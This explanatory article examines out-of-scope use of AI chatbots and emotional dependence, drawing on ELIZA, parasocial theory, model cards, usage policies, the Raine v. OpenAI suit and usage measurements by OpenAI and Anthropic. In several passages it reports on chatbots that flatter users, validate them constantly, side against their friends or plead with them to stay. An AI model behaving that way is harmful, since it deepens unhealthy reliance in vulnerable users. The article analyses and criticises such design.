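# Out-of-scope use of AI chatbots and harmful patterns of dependence

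## Chatbots, their intended uses, and the difference between reliance and harm

Out-of-scope use of an AI chatbot is use for a purpose that its makers did not design, test or offer it for. Examples include a student talking to a homework helper about a break-up, or someone asking a shop's customer-service bot whether the neighbours are spying on them. Such use does not necessarily break a rule or hurt anyone, and some people find it helpful. It matters partly because makers can vouch only for what they have checked. Also, many of the purposes people come to use chatbots for, such as company, comfort, therapy or deciding what is real, can lead them to depend on the chatbot. Some of that dependence is like relying on a friend or a diary, but some of it damages lives. Distinguishing the two requires more careful wording than public debate usually uses.

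### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing. This produces a model that will continue text in almost any voice, helpful or not, so developers add preference training. People, or a second model that imitates their judgements, rate the model's replies, and training shifts the model towards whatever kinds of reply they rate higher.

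The next component is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. It may be written by the company that built the model or by a business customer that rents the model for its own app. Different prompts can make the same model act as a patient maths tutor or a devoted girlfriend. The finished product adds the app, its memory of earlier conversations, a name, perhaps a face or voice, notifications and a subscription. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, likewise define a chatbot of this kind as a whole software system, in which personality and memory are settings.

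If a chatbot greets someone with "I missed you", the phrase might come from any of these layers. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) distinguish human-like cues that designers add on purpose, such as a name or a typing icon, from those that arise unintentionally because the training text is full of people describing their own feelings. Deleting a line from the system prompt may remove the deliberate cues but not the unintentional ones.

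A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot that a company offers for many tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is one that a company sells, or a user sets up, as a friend, partner or character. The same product can serve as both, since a user may instruct a general-purpose assistant to play a boyfriend. What counts as out of scope also depends on the kind of chatbot. The makers of a companion chatbot invite users to confide in it, so they expect personal disclosures but might not expect a request for a diagnosis.

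### Why people confide in programs

People confided in the first well-known chatbot almost as soon as they could type to it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at MIT that searched each typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the highest-ranking one. For example, a rule turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you" by finding "you" and "me", discarding the words before "you", and putting the words between them into a template. If the program found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

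ELIZA's procedure involves no understanding, and Weizenbaum chose a kind of conversation in which this would not show. The main script imitated a psychotherapist. A therapist who hears about a long boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats" does not seem ignorant, because the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient, and it protects the patient's "sense of being heard and understood". Some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum worried more broadly that people who credit a program with understanding may then credit it with judgement, and wrote that "a certain danger lurks there".

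IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users told ELIZA about problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood none of it. His secretary, who had watched the work for months, wanted to talk to it alone. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted cases. But ELIZA was built for studying conversation, and people were confiding in it during short trial sessions, which makes this a fair candidate for the first out-of-scope use of a chatbot. The design encouraged this use, since ELIZA worked best when someone told users beforehand to talk as they would to a psychiatrist. The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is now called the ELIZA effect.

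Better evidence came in the 1990s. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments by Nass, Steuer and Tauber in which participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. One explanation is that people know other people best, so they use that knowledge to make sense of anything that behaves a little like a person. Another is that people see machines as human because they want to predict what is in front of them and because they want company. In one study, participants whom the experimenters had made more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human.

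Later researchers doubt that people apply one social script to every machine, and think people adjust to the cues each machine gives. A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, summarised by Ferrario and colleagues, found that human-like cues in text chatbots have a small positive effect on users' social responses, which varies with the type of cue and the task. Giving a chatbot a first name will not make most people fond of it. But the average effect can be small even when a few people respond strongly, and questions about dependence are mostly about those people.

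Language models also make it easier for users to believe that a chatbot understands them. ELIZA discarded nearly everything typed into it, and Weizenbaum expected the illusion to collapse once a user had to explain away too many odd replies. A modern chatbot's replies follow the content of the conversation, sometimes across months, so users have much less to explain away.

### One-sided bonds

Ten years before ELIZA, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named a similar attachment that audiences form with radio and television personalities. They called it parasocial, a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). The host looks into the camera and seems to speak to each viewer, who comes to feel that they know each other.

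The word "parasocial" fits chatbots less obviously than its recent popularity suggests. Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* describes television as one-sided because the performer's actions reach the viewer but the viewer's reactions cannot reach the performer. A chatbot does receive the user's reactions, and it sends a tailored reply within seconds. *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (Maeda and Quan-Haase, 2024) still applies the word, describing the exchange as two lines of one-way communication because the program has no grasp of the shared situation that the user believes they are both talking about, and the user fills in what is missing. The paper adds that people can treat a chatbot as someone out of habit, play or immersion, without being deluded. Ordinary usage now extends the word to AI as well. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition, quoted in the University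 of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025), covers a felt connection with an artificial intelligence. Smithsonian Magazine's *Feel a Connection to a Celebrity You’ve Never Met?* dates that addition to September 2025.

*Revisiting parasocial theory in fan studies* (Groszman, 2020) points out that Horton and Wohl, who wrote the older theory, thought parasocial bonds complement a normal social life for the vast majority of people. They called a bond pathological only when it replaces all of a person's real relationships, or when the person carries it on in defiance of reality, believing it mutual and expecting something in return. Horton and Wohl were writing an essay and had little data, but Groszman reports that later research on fans found no simple link between poor social lives and strong parasocial bonds. The picture for chatbots may be different, since Akbulut and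 colleagues cite work in which persistently lonely people were likely to seek out virtual companions and become attached to them. The second kind of pathological bond is also surely easier to form now, because a chatbot can tell a particular user, by name, that the love is mutual, which no television host ever did.

### Misuse, and where out-of-scope use fits

Engineers who study automation have their own vocabulary for people and machines that fit together badly. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four things:

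- *Use*: an operator chooses to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse*: the operator relies on it too much, and so fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions.
- *Disuse*: the operator neglects or underuses it, often because its alarms have gone off falsely too many times.
- *Abuse*: designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for what this does to human performance.

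The closest concept to out-of-scope use is misuse, which Lee and See's *Trust in automation* restates as what happens when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and rely on automation inappropriately. One of its examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Someone who takes a general-purpose assistant for a therapist may be violating an assumption in the same way, such as the assumption that somebody else is watching over the patient.

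Out-of-scope use and misuse don't always coincide, though. A student who copies a wrong answer from a homework chatbot is misusing it, even though homework is within its scope. A widower who tells the same chatbot about his day is using it outside its scope, but he may be relying on it only for what it can provide. A more basic difference is that anyone can check whether a navigation system is keeping a ship on course, but there is no agreed measure of whether a chatbot is working as a confidant.

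The fourth category, abuse, is the one most often misread. In the 1997 sense, abuse is something designers and managers do, and Parasuraman and Riley note that it can lead to misuse by operators. If a company trains a chatbot to flatter, or builds an app that pleads with people to stay, calling the result user misuse blames users for the company's choices. Chatbot design can also lead to disuse. If an assistant prints a helpline number every time someone mentions a bad day, users may learn to ignore the number even when they need it.

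Lee and See draw two more distinctions that apply well to chatbots. First, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can trust a chatbot but seldom use it, or rely on it every night without trusting it much. Second, trust can be more or less specific to a function. When it is less specific, a person who has come to trust a chatbot on chemistry may also trust its advice about heartbreak.

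### Five things that look alike

Take an invented user, Ines, who is nineteen, in the first year of a chemistry degree, and has a general-purpose assistant on her phone.

In October, a student works through chemistry problem sets with a chatbot for two hours every night. This is *heavy use*, which means using a product for more hours, messages or days than most of its users do. Heavy use doesn't require any particular feelings about the chatbot. This student would readily switch to a cheaper assistant that was just as good at chemistry.

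In November, Ines fails a chemistry test. Between two questions about equilibrium constants, she tells the chatbot she is too stupid for the course, and it replies kindly. Some weeks later she mostly opens the app to go over her day, and the chemistry comes second or not at all. This gradual change of purpose is use drift, and it has led to *emotional reliance*, a term that applies only if she regularly turns to the chatbot for comfort or to steady her mood. Her total time on the app may well have dropped, to twenty minutes a night, so counting hours would miss the change or suggest an improvement. Whether her use is now out of scope depends on what the company designed, tested and offered the assistant for. She might also refuse to switch to a cheaper rival. Akbulut and colleagues report that reluctance among people who felt close to their voice assistants, and take it as a sign of emotional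 dependence. Even so, Ines rings her sister on Sundays, sees her friends and sleeps better for having talked to the chatbot. Horton and Wohl would have called this a complement to her social life, and calling it harmful would require some further fact.

*Emotional overreliance* requires at least one of three such facts. Ines's reliance may have become compulsive, so that she reaches for the phone whenever she feels worried and cannot sit through a seminar without it. It may have become exclusive, so that the Sunday calls have stopped and nobody but the chatbot knows how she is. Or it may be damaging her autonomy, so that she won't decide whether to accept an invitation or answer a message until the chatbot approves. Twenty minutes of use a night is enough for the second and third. Ines sincerely says she knows the chatbot is only a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary knew about ELIZA, but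 that doesn't settle whether she is overreliant.

Ines's use is *problematic* if she finds it hard to control and it interferes with the rest of her life. For example, she might mean to stop at midnight, still be typing at three, and miss her morning lectures week after week. The use need not be emotional. It would still be problematic if she spent those hours inventing a detective story with the chatbot. Overreliance doesn't imply problematic use. If Ines confides only in the chatbot, but does so for twenty minutes before a sensible bedtime, she has no trouble controlling her use and misses no lectures.

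A chatbot causes *harm* only if something in the user's life is worse than it would have been without the chatbot, or with a better one. Overreliance that damages autonomy is harmful by definition, but harm from compulsive or exclusive overreliance has to be established separately. Suppose Ines's closest friendship has ended by spring. If she withdrew because the chatbot was easier company, or because it kept agreeing that her friend was selfish, this is relational harm, which is damage to a user or to the user's human relationships that arises within or through the relationship with a chatbot. If her friend moved away in December and Ines turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, her chatbot use is a consequence of the loss and may even have softened it. A transcript from April could, on its own, fit either explanation.

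Harm can also occur without any of the other four. If Ines had asked on her first evening whether she could take two medicines together, and got a wrong answer, she could have ended up in hospital even though she was a light user with no attachment to the chatbot.

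## Deciding whether a use is outside a chatbot's scope

It is hard to settle whether Ines's nightly talks were out of scope, because companies rarely describe a chatbot's scope in one place. A developer, regulator or clinician who has to decide will normally need the model card, the usage policy, the system prompt and the product's advertising. Different people write these for different readers, and the documents can contradict one another.

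### The model card

A model card is a short record that developers publish alongside a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed one or two pages on what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. It recommended that every card include an entry on out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. In this entry, the developer names technology that people might confuse the model with and related contexts in which users might try it, and recommends something better suited if possible. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one.

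That sample suited the programs they had in mind, such as a detector of toxic comments, which did one job and failed on certain inputs. A language model accepts any text, so its developers have to write the entry about purposes instead of inputs. They have to imagine what people will wrongly try, so the entry also becomes a record of the uses they foresaw, though they may not intend this.

BLOOM is an open model from 2022 that writes in 46 languages. BigScience (2022), the volunteer project behind it, used the model card to rule out "high-stakes settings" and any use with "material consequences on an individual's livelihood or wellbeing". The examples cover medicine, law, politics, finance and the scoring of people for jobs or credit. BigScience listed deliberate harm, such as spam or harassment, separately as "misuse". It did not mention companionship, but relying on BLOOM for support through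 a divorce surely has consequences for someone's wellbeing, so the wording covers it. Other parts of the card make the scope less clear. BigScience put the general public first among the intended users, but warned that the model may lead people to think it sentient. It also listed summarisation as an intended use and "creating reliable summaries" as an out-of-scope one.

Many developers write much less than this. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 265 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share models, after filtering 2,347 for ethical content and removing near-duplicates. Only 26.79% ruled any use out of scope, and the share among all open models is probably lower, because the filter had already removed documents with nothing on ethics. Of the 87 out-of-scope statements found, about 53% concerned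 critical tasks, such as producing facts or deciding whom to hire. Another 31% concerned deployment, such as warnings against putting a research model into a commercial product. The remaining 14 or so covered everything else, including people talking to a model without safeguards. The study covers open models, not ChatGPT or Claude. Still, if a card has no entry on emotional support, the most likely explanation is that nobody thought about it, so the omission doesn't imply that the developer approves of that use.

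### The usage policy and the system prompt

A model card describes a model but does not bind anyone. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) write that ethics deals with how people ought to use a technology, law with how they shall use it, and computer science with how they can. BigScience connected the three by drawing on BLOOM's model card when it drafted the model's licence, which a rights holder can enforce.

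The enforceable document for a commercial chatbot is its usage policy or terms of use, which users accept when they sign up. Much of it consists of prohibitions. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's terms bar users from asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm or suicide. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be over 18. An adult who talks to either chatbot about his day or his late wife breaks neither rule. The rules allow these conversations, but that doesn't show that anyone built the chatbot for grieving people or checked how it responds to them.

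The system prompt can narrow the scope much further. Anthropic calls a business that builds a product on its model an operator. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and is used in Claude's training. It allows operators to confine Claude to their core use case. One sample instruction is "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested". Claude should follow it because a business could plausibly have a good reason for it and the potential for harm is low.

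Operators cannot turn off some of Claude's protections for users. Whatever the operator's prompt, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. This matters because users who can't see the prompt have no other way to learn that the operator has ruled their problem out. Claude should also refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

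Many operators will write prompts that don't mention loneliness or grief. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help by default in such gaps, within the spirit of the operator's instructions. In their example, a customer-service bot for one software product answers a general coding question. They ask for more caution as the stakes rise, so the same bot should hesitate over a question about medication overdoses and suggest better resources.

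Zhou (2026) sets a stricter rule in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, which covers assistants inside clinical and other regulated software. Zhou counts any advice beyond a feature's declared function as out of scope, even if it is correct. The assistant should refuse or redirect, and testers should check that it does. This rule makes sense in a clinical research platform, where the function is narrow and other people handle the rest. It is much less useful for a general-purpose assistant, whose declared function is so broad that almost nothing falls outside it.

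Both describe what should happen. Anthropic says that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, so an evaluator has to test the product as well as read the prompt.

### Advertising, and documents that disagree

Many users will have read none of this and will know the product only from its advertising. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that people make chatbots a core part of their care even though companies may not market them as therapy. They want US state attorneys general to act against misleading labels such as "therapy bot" or "clinical grade".

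Suppose a company advertises an app as a friend who is always there, while its terms tell users not to rely on the app for emotional support. The terms may help the company in court, but the advertisement is better evidence of what the company offered. No single document is decisive in every case, because each is evidence of something different. For instance, an operator can forbid uses that the model's developer allows, but neither a prompt nor an advertisement can substitute for testing that was never done.

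### Four tests

It is easier to take the questions separately:

- *Permission.* Do the usage policy and the system prompt allow the use?
- *Design.* Did the company build the product for this purpose, or offer it for this purpose? The evidence is in the card's intended uses, the prompt, the features and the advertising.
- *Testing.* Did anyone check how the chatbot does at this purpose, with people like these, over conversations as long as theirs? Only evaluation results can show this.
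- *Foreseeability.* Could the company have expected people to use the product this way? Useful evidence includes the card's out-of-scope entry, the policy's prohibitions, the company's usage data and published research.

A use is within a chatbot's scope only if the company designed the chatbot for that use and tested it for that use. If either condition is unmet, the use is out of scope even when every rule allows it. Permission matters only for judging whether the user broke a rule, and foreseeability matters for judging how much the company should have done in advance. For example, suppose a company sells a companion chatbot as a comfort to the bereaved but has never tested it with bereaved people. This use is out of scope because the company didn't test for it, even though it designed the chatbot for that purpose, and the fault is plainly the company's.

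The EU AI Act of 2024 defines two relevant terms. A system's *intended purpose* is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. A company's advertisements therefore count as well as its manual. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, must assess the risks of both. A general-purpose assistant used for companionship will usually fall outside the high-risk category, so here the definitions are more useful for judging whether a use is out of scope than for establishing legal duties.

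The word "misuse" has at least three meanings. BigScience and Gao and colleagues use it only for deliberate harm. Parasuraman and Riley used it to mean relying on automation too much. The EU definition covers any foreseeable departure from the intended purpose, so a lonely teenager can misuse a chatbot without doing anything wrong.

Another comparison, which Gao and colleagues mention in passing, is with off-label prescribing, where a doctor prescribes a drug for a condition it wasn't approved to treat. This is lawful and often sensible, which is a good reason not to treat out-of-scope use as wrongdoing in itself. But the doctor knows the patient, watches for side effects and answers for the decision, and someone who turns a homework helper into a confidant has no such person. Some of the safety findings from the drug's original trials will also carry over to the new use, whereas a chatbot's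 score on algebra problems is no guide to its effect on a person in distress.

### Whether a company can call it misuse

Courts have begun to hear arguments about scope. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, are suing the company in California. OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Booth (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide* that the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and pointed to Raine's "misuse" of it. TechSpot gives the fuller wording, which blames the harm in whole or in part on "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". In a public statement from the same week, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI omits the misuse argument and says that the court needs the full picture, including difficult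 facts about Raine's mental health and circumstances.

Lawyers tend to plead every defence that might succeed, so this list isn't necessarily OpenAI's considered view of what ChatGPT is for. Still, it corresponds to the tests: "unauthorised" concerns permission, "unintended" concerns design and "unforeseeable" concerns foreseeability. No item on the list concerns testing.

The terms of use support the permission argument. The foreseeability argument looks much weaker, because a company doesn't prohibit questions about suicide unless it expects some users to ask them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That may help the company on causation, but it also suggests that OpenAI had prepared the product for such conversations.

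OpenAI had also published a warning about emotional reliance in the system card for GPT-4o, the model that Raine used. A system card is similar to a model card but longer, and OpenAI released this one in August 2024, the month before Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. OpenAI wrote the passage after seeing early testers address the model in language that suggested a bond. The warning makes it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a student to start confiding in the product. It is still limited evidence, because a company can foresee attachment without foreseeing a death, and OpenAI was thinking particularly of the model's human-sounding voice.

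Deciding whether a use is out of scope is hard partly because one conversation can include several uses. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide "treatment or advice or companionship", and that conversations that start innocuously can evolve in various directions. Users accept the terms once, usually with a harmless purpose in mind, and nobody asks them to accept again when the subject changes.

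Anthropic has been more direct about the gap between design and use. In a 2025 report on how people turn to Claude for support, advice and companionship, the company wrote that it had not designed Claude for emotional support and connection. Yet Askell and Carlsmith give guidance for this use, writing that Claude can support a person who relies on it emotionally while showing concern that the person has other good sources of support. The two positions are compatible, because a company can plan for a use it doesn't intend, as car makers do for crashes. But once it has planned for a use, it can no longer claim that the use was unforeseeable.

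### Constrained choice, and the reply to it

Vecchione and colleagues dispute the misuse defence's assumption that users had a reasonable alternative and chose badly. Over six months they studied 18 adults in the US who already used chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. All 18 gave interviews, and smaller groups kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups and gave exit interviews. The study was open to users of purpose-built mental health chatbots, but every participant used a general-purpose one.

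Most participants had started using the chatbot for work, school assignments or planning, and drifted towards personal matters without noticing. Many had tried to get other help. They described having no insurance, facing waiting lists of several months, and losing therapy when they lost a job. One could afford neither $200 nor the reduced rate that an online therapy company offered. Others had friends but did not want to burden them. Participants often knew that the chatbot flattered them and that their data might not be private, but they continued because stopping meant losing the support they had.

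Vecchione and colleagues conclude that continued use isn't evidence of trust or acceptance. They argue that warnings will not change much, because these users lack options more than they lack information. The chatbots' design also deepens the reliance, they argue, through constant validation and replies that keep a conversation going. They write that a company that builds in such features and then describes dependency as user misuse is "drawing a defensive legal boundary rather than meeting an ethical obligation".

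Interviews with eighteen volunteers can show that constrained choice happens, but not how common it is. The sample left out people in acute distress and may over-represent people who think hard about their own chatbot use. The researchers say they began with the view that existing AI governance is inadequate. Their argument is strongest as a defence of users. It is weaker at showing what a company owes people because the health system has failed them, and there it relies mostly on the claim about design.

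Wide use does not make a system fit for the purpose. Many people who couldn't see a doctor would take a stranger's leftover antibiotics, whether or not the pills were right for them. Vecchione and colleagues accept this, and point out that general-purpose chatbots have not gone through clinical validation and that favourable results from studies of purpose-built therapy chatbots don't carry over to them. Company employees with a financial stake ran several of those studies. Vecchione and colleagues also warn companies against citing the good experiences of participants in their own study as proof of safety.

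The two arguments can both be right, because constrained choice bears on whether to blame the user, while the reply bears on whether the chatbot does the job well. Together they put pressure on the company, because the more people rely on a chatbot for lack of alternatives, the less the company can claim to be surprised by that use or excuse leaving it untested.

### A homework assistant at eleven at night

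Another invented case is a homework app for secondary-school pupils. The company that sells it rents a general-purpose model and uses the system prompt to instruct it to help with school subjects, be warm and encouraging, and remember what each pupil finds hard. The terms forbid requests about self-harm and do not mention feelings. The company advertises the app as "a study buddy who never sleeps". Tomas, who is fifteen, opens the app at eleven every night for six weeks. He does ten minutes of algebra and then writes for an hour about his parents' separation and how worthless he feels.

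Tomas's use has been permitted so far, since neither the terms nor the prompt rules out talking about a separation. If he asks one night about hurting himself, that message breaks the terms. A clinician should take the message very seriously as a sign of how he is, but the breach doesn't affect whether the app suits him, which was just as doubtful the night before.

For the most part, the company did not design the app to help with distress. It built the app for school subjects and gave it no way to bring in a counsellor. The advertisement makes this less clear, because a buddy who never sleeps sounds like company at night, and a regulator could count that promise towards the app's intended purpose under the EU definition. It seems fair to say that the company hinted at companionship but never offered help with distress. The app's warm tone is useful for teaching, but it also makes the app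 easier to confide in.

The company clearly did not test the app for Tomas's use. It checked the algebra and whether single replies were suitable for teenagers, but never examined what happens when an unhappy fifteen-year-old comes back every night for weeks. Checking single replies is not enough because, as Vecchione and colleagues argue, a reply may be acceptable in isolation and still contribute to a harmful pattern over time. The lack of testing alone would put Tomas's use out of scope, even if the company had advertised the app as a counsellor.

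Foreseeability is the easiest of the four to judge. Because the company sells to teenagers, advertises the app for late nights and tells the model to be warm and to remember things, it should have expected before launch that users would confide in the chatbot. By the sixth week, its own records would show long sessions near midnight that included very little algebra, so the company either knows about this kind of use or has not checked.

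Tomas's use is therefore out of scope, mostly permitted and easy to foresee, so the company has to respond to it. It could design and test the app for pupils in distress, which would be slow and expensive. Or it could restrict the app to schoolwork by adding a line to the prompt, which would take a minute, but Tomas would only find out when he turned to the app at eleven that night. At the very least, the app would have to tell him plainly what it can no longer help with and where he can find a person who will, and the company shouldn't assume that he already has someone to talk to.

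## Finding out what people use a chatbot for, and how that changes

The company behind Tomas's homework app could learn about his late-night writing by reading his chats, but he probably wouldn't want a stranger to read them, and no company has the staff to read everyone's. Developers instead run automatic classifiers over a sample of conversations, group conversations after removing identifying details, or survey users and link their answers to usage records.

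### Measuring use without reading the chats

In this work, a classifier is usually a language model that answers one question about a conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, uses 25 such questions. One is whether the chatbot's message includes a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie", and the model answers yes, no or unsure. The model first answers five broad questions, about loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. It answers a narrower question, such as the one about pet names, only if the answer to a related broad question was positive. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion. The program that runs the classifiers stores the answers without the text, so no employee reads the chats.

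Some classifier mistakes are systematic. For example, if one positive message is enough to flag a whole conversation, long conversations will be wrongly flagged more often than short ones. Phang and colleagues also analysed only English text, and checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples.

Classification errors distort results most when the behavior being measured is rare. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are heavily attached to a chatbot, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It will flag about 2,350 people, roughly 1,000 of them wrongly. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, it will flag more than 11,000 people, nearly nine in ten of them wrongly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000,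 where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Classifiers also detect only the uses that somebody thought to look for. Clustering can find others. In Anthropic's tool, Clio, a model first briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model titles and describes each group. Analysts see the groups and their sizes.

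The titles of Clio's groups can mislead. In one Anthropic study, Clio put a group called "navigate romantic relationship challenges" under companionship, though most of those people may just have wanted advice about a partner. A more serious limitation is that Clio summarises each conversation separately. If Ines asks about equilibrium constants in October and about loneliness in December, Clio counts her once in each of two groups, and nothing shows that both conversations came from the same person.

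Surveys can cover things that chat logs don't record, such as what a person hoped to get from the chatbot. Phang and colleagues showed ChatGPT users a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions, received 4,076 responses and linked them to the respondents' accounts. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the emotional classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. This comparison covered only about 400 people because it was limited to survey respondents who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. The respondents were also volunteers, and the pop-up appeared on the website, although the voice feature under study was at first available only on phones.

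### What the logs show

Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers over more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature that lets people talk aloud with the model. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who had ranked among the day's top 1,000 by number of voice messages. The power users triggered every classifier more often, and triggered some classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

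The differences among the power users were much larger. Of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the majority set off a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers went off regularly only for the top tenth, and for a few people they did so in more than half of all conversations. An average across the platform would hide these people almost completely. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, describes emotional engagement as rare, which is true of conversations but reveals little about the people in that top tenth. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers went off three to ten times as often in voice as in text.

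Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It first removed requests to produce content, such as stories or blog posts, then kept the conversations that a classifier labelled as counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the sample, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

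Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports how the classifications were checked. Three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and their labels matched the model's 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation. That is decent agreement for broad categories, but it leaves the smallest percentages uncertain. In another check, 14% of the emotionally significant conversations fell outside the categories, often because they concerned medical information, dreams or poetry. Someone who asks about a frightening lump may therefore not be counted in the 2.9%.

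The figure for roleplay is also low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay and requires users to be adults, so the figure can't be applied to Character.AI or to a homework app for teenagers.

A year later, Anthropic published a figure that looks much higher. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% of those were requests for personal guidance, meaning users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%.

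The 6% and the earlier 2.9% count different things, so they don't show that emotional use doubled. The 6% includes people who ask whether to pay off a credit card before saving, most likely absent from the 2.9%, and leaves out people who only want company, whom the 2.9% includes. The newer figure shows that people ask Claude about decisions in their own lives fairly often, and that most of those decisions have little to do with companionship. Some users told Claude that they were asking an AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, a reason many of the participants interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues had also given.

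In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. People quote this estimate more often than any other. OpenAI was looking for patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That is closer to emotional overreliance than to reliance, so most people who confide in ChatGPT wouldn't count. OpenAI called the analysis initial, said the figures might change materially as its methods and users changed, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. It did not say how many of the flags behind the estimate were false, and with a share this small, false flags could change the number a great deal.

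### From a share to a number of people

Platformer calculated that the 0.15% was 1.2 million people, since more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The research firm Sacra reports that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, put weekly users at 1.2 billion on November 2, 2026. 0.15% of that is 1.8 million people.

The larger figure, 1.8 million, is less certain than the smaller one because it applies a share from October 2025 to a user base 50% larger. People who joined later may use the chatbot differently, and OpenAI has also changed its models, partly to discourage attachment. The figure is best read as the size of the problem if only the number of users had changed.

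Both headcounts also cover a single week, so they don't show whether the attachment lasts. If the same people show attachment every week, the total for a year will be about the same as for a week. If most of the people counted have one bad week and then stop, the yearly total could be many times larger, but the typical case would be much less worrying.

The share of users who show attachment (0.15%) is higher than the share of messages that do (0.03%) because a user can be counted on the basis of a few messages, while all their other messages, about recipes or spreadsheets, lower the message share. If 10,000 users each send 100 messages a week, the two percentages give 15 attached users and 300 messages that show attachment. That is 20 messages per attached user, a fifth of what each one sends. But attached users may well write more than others. If they each send 500 messages a week, the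 same percentages mean that only about 4% of their messages show attachment. A company that publishes only the message share makes the problem look a fifth as large as one that publishes only the user share, and neither figure measures how much of an attached person's use is emotional.

It is even harder to work out how many people a share of conversations represents. Anthropic's 2.9% could come from a few users who have such conversations constantly or from many who have them occasionally. No category in its sample averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few very active users did not produce the result. But a random sample will usually include only one or two conversations from any one person, even someone who comes back every night, and Anthropic notes that the low average doesn't rule out such users. For the 6% figure, filtering for unique users stops heavy users from being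 counted many times, but someone who seeks personal guidance in one conversation out of ten will usually be sampled in one of the other nine. The share of users who ever ask Claude for such guidance must therefore be higher than 6%.

Conversations also vary in length. Tomas might keep one chat open for six weeks while a classmate starts a new one for every sum, so a count of conversations would include forty from the classmate and only one from him.

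### How use drifts

Each of these shares describes use at a single point in time, so none of them can show use drift, such as Ines's move from using the chatbot for chemistry to using it for comfort. To observe drift, a researcher has to record the same person's purposes at least twice.

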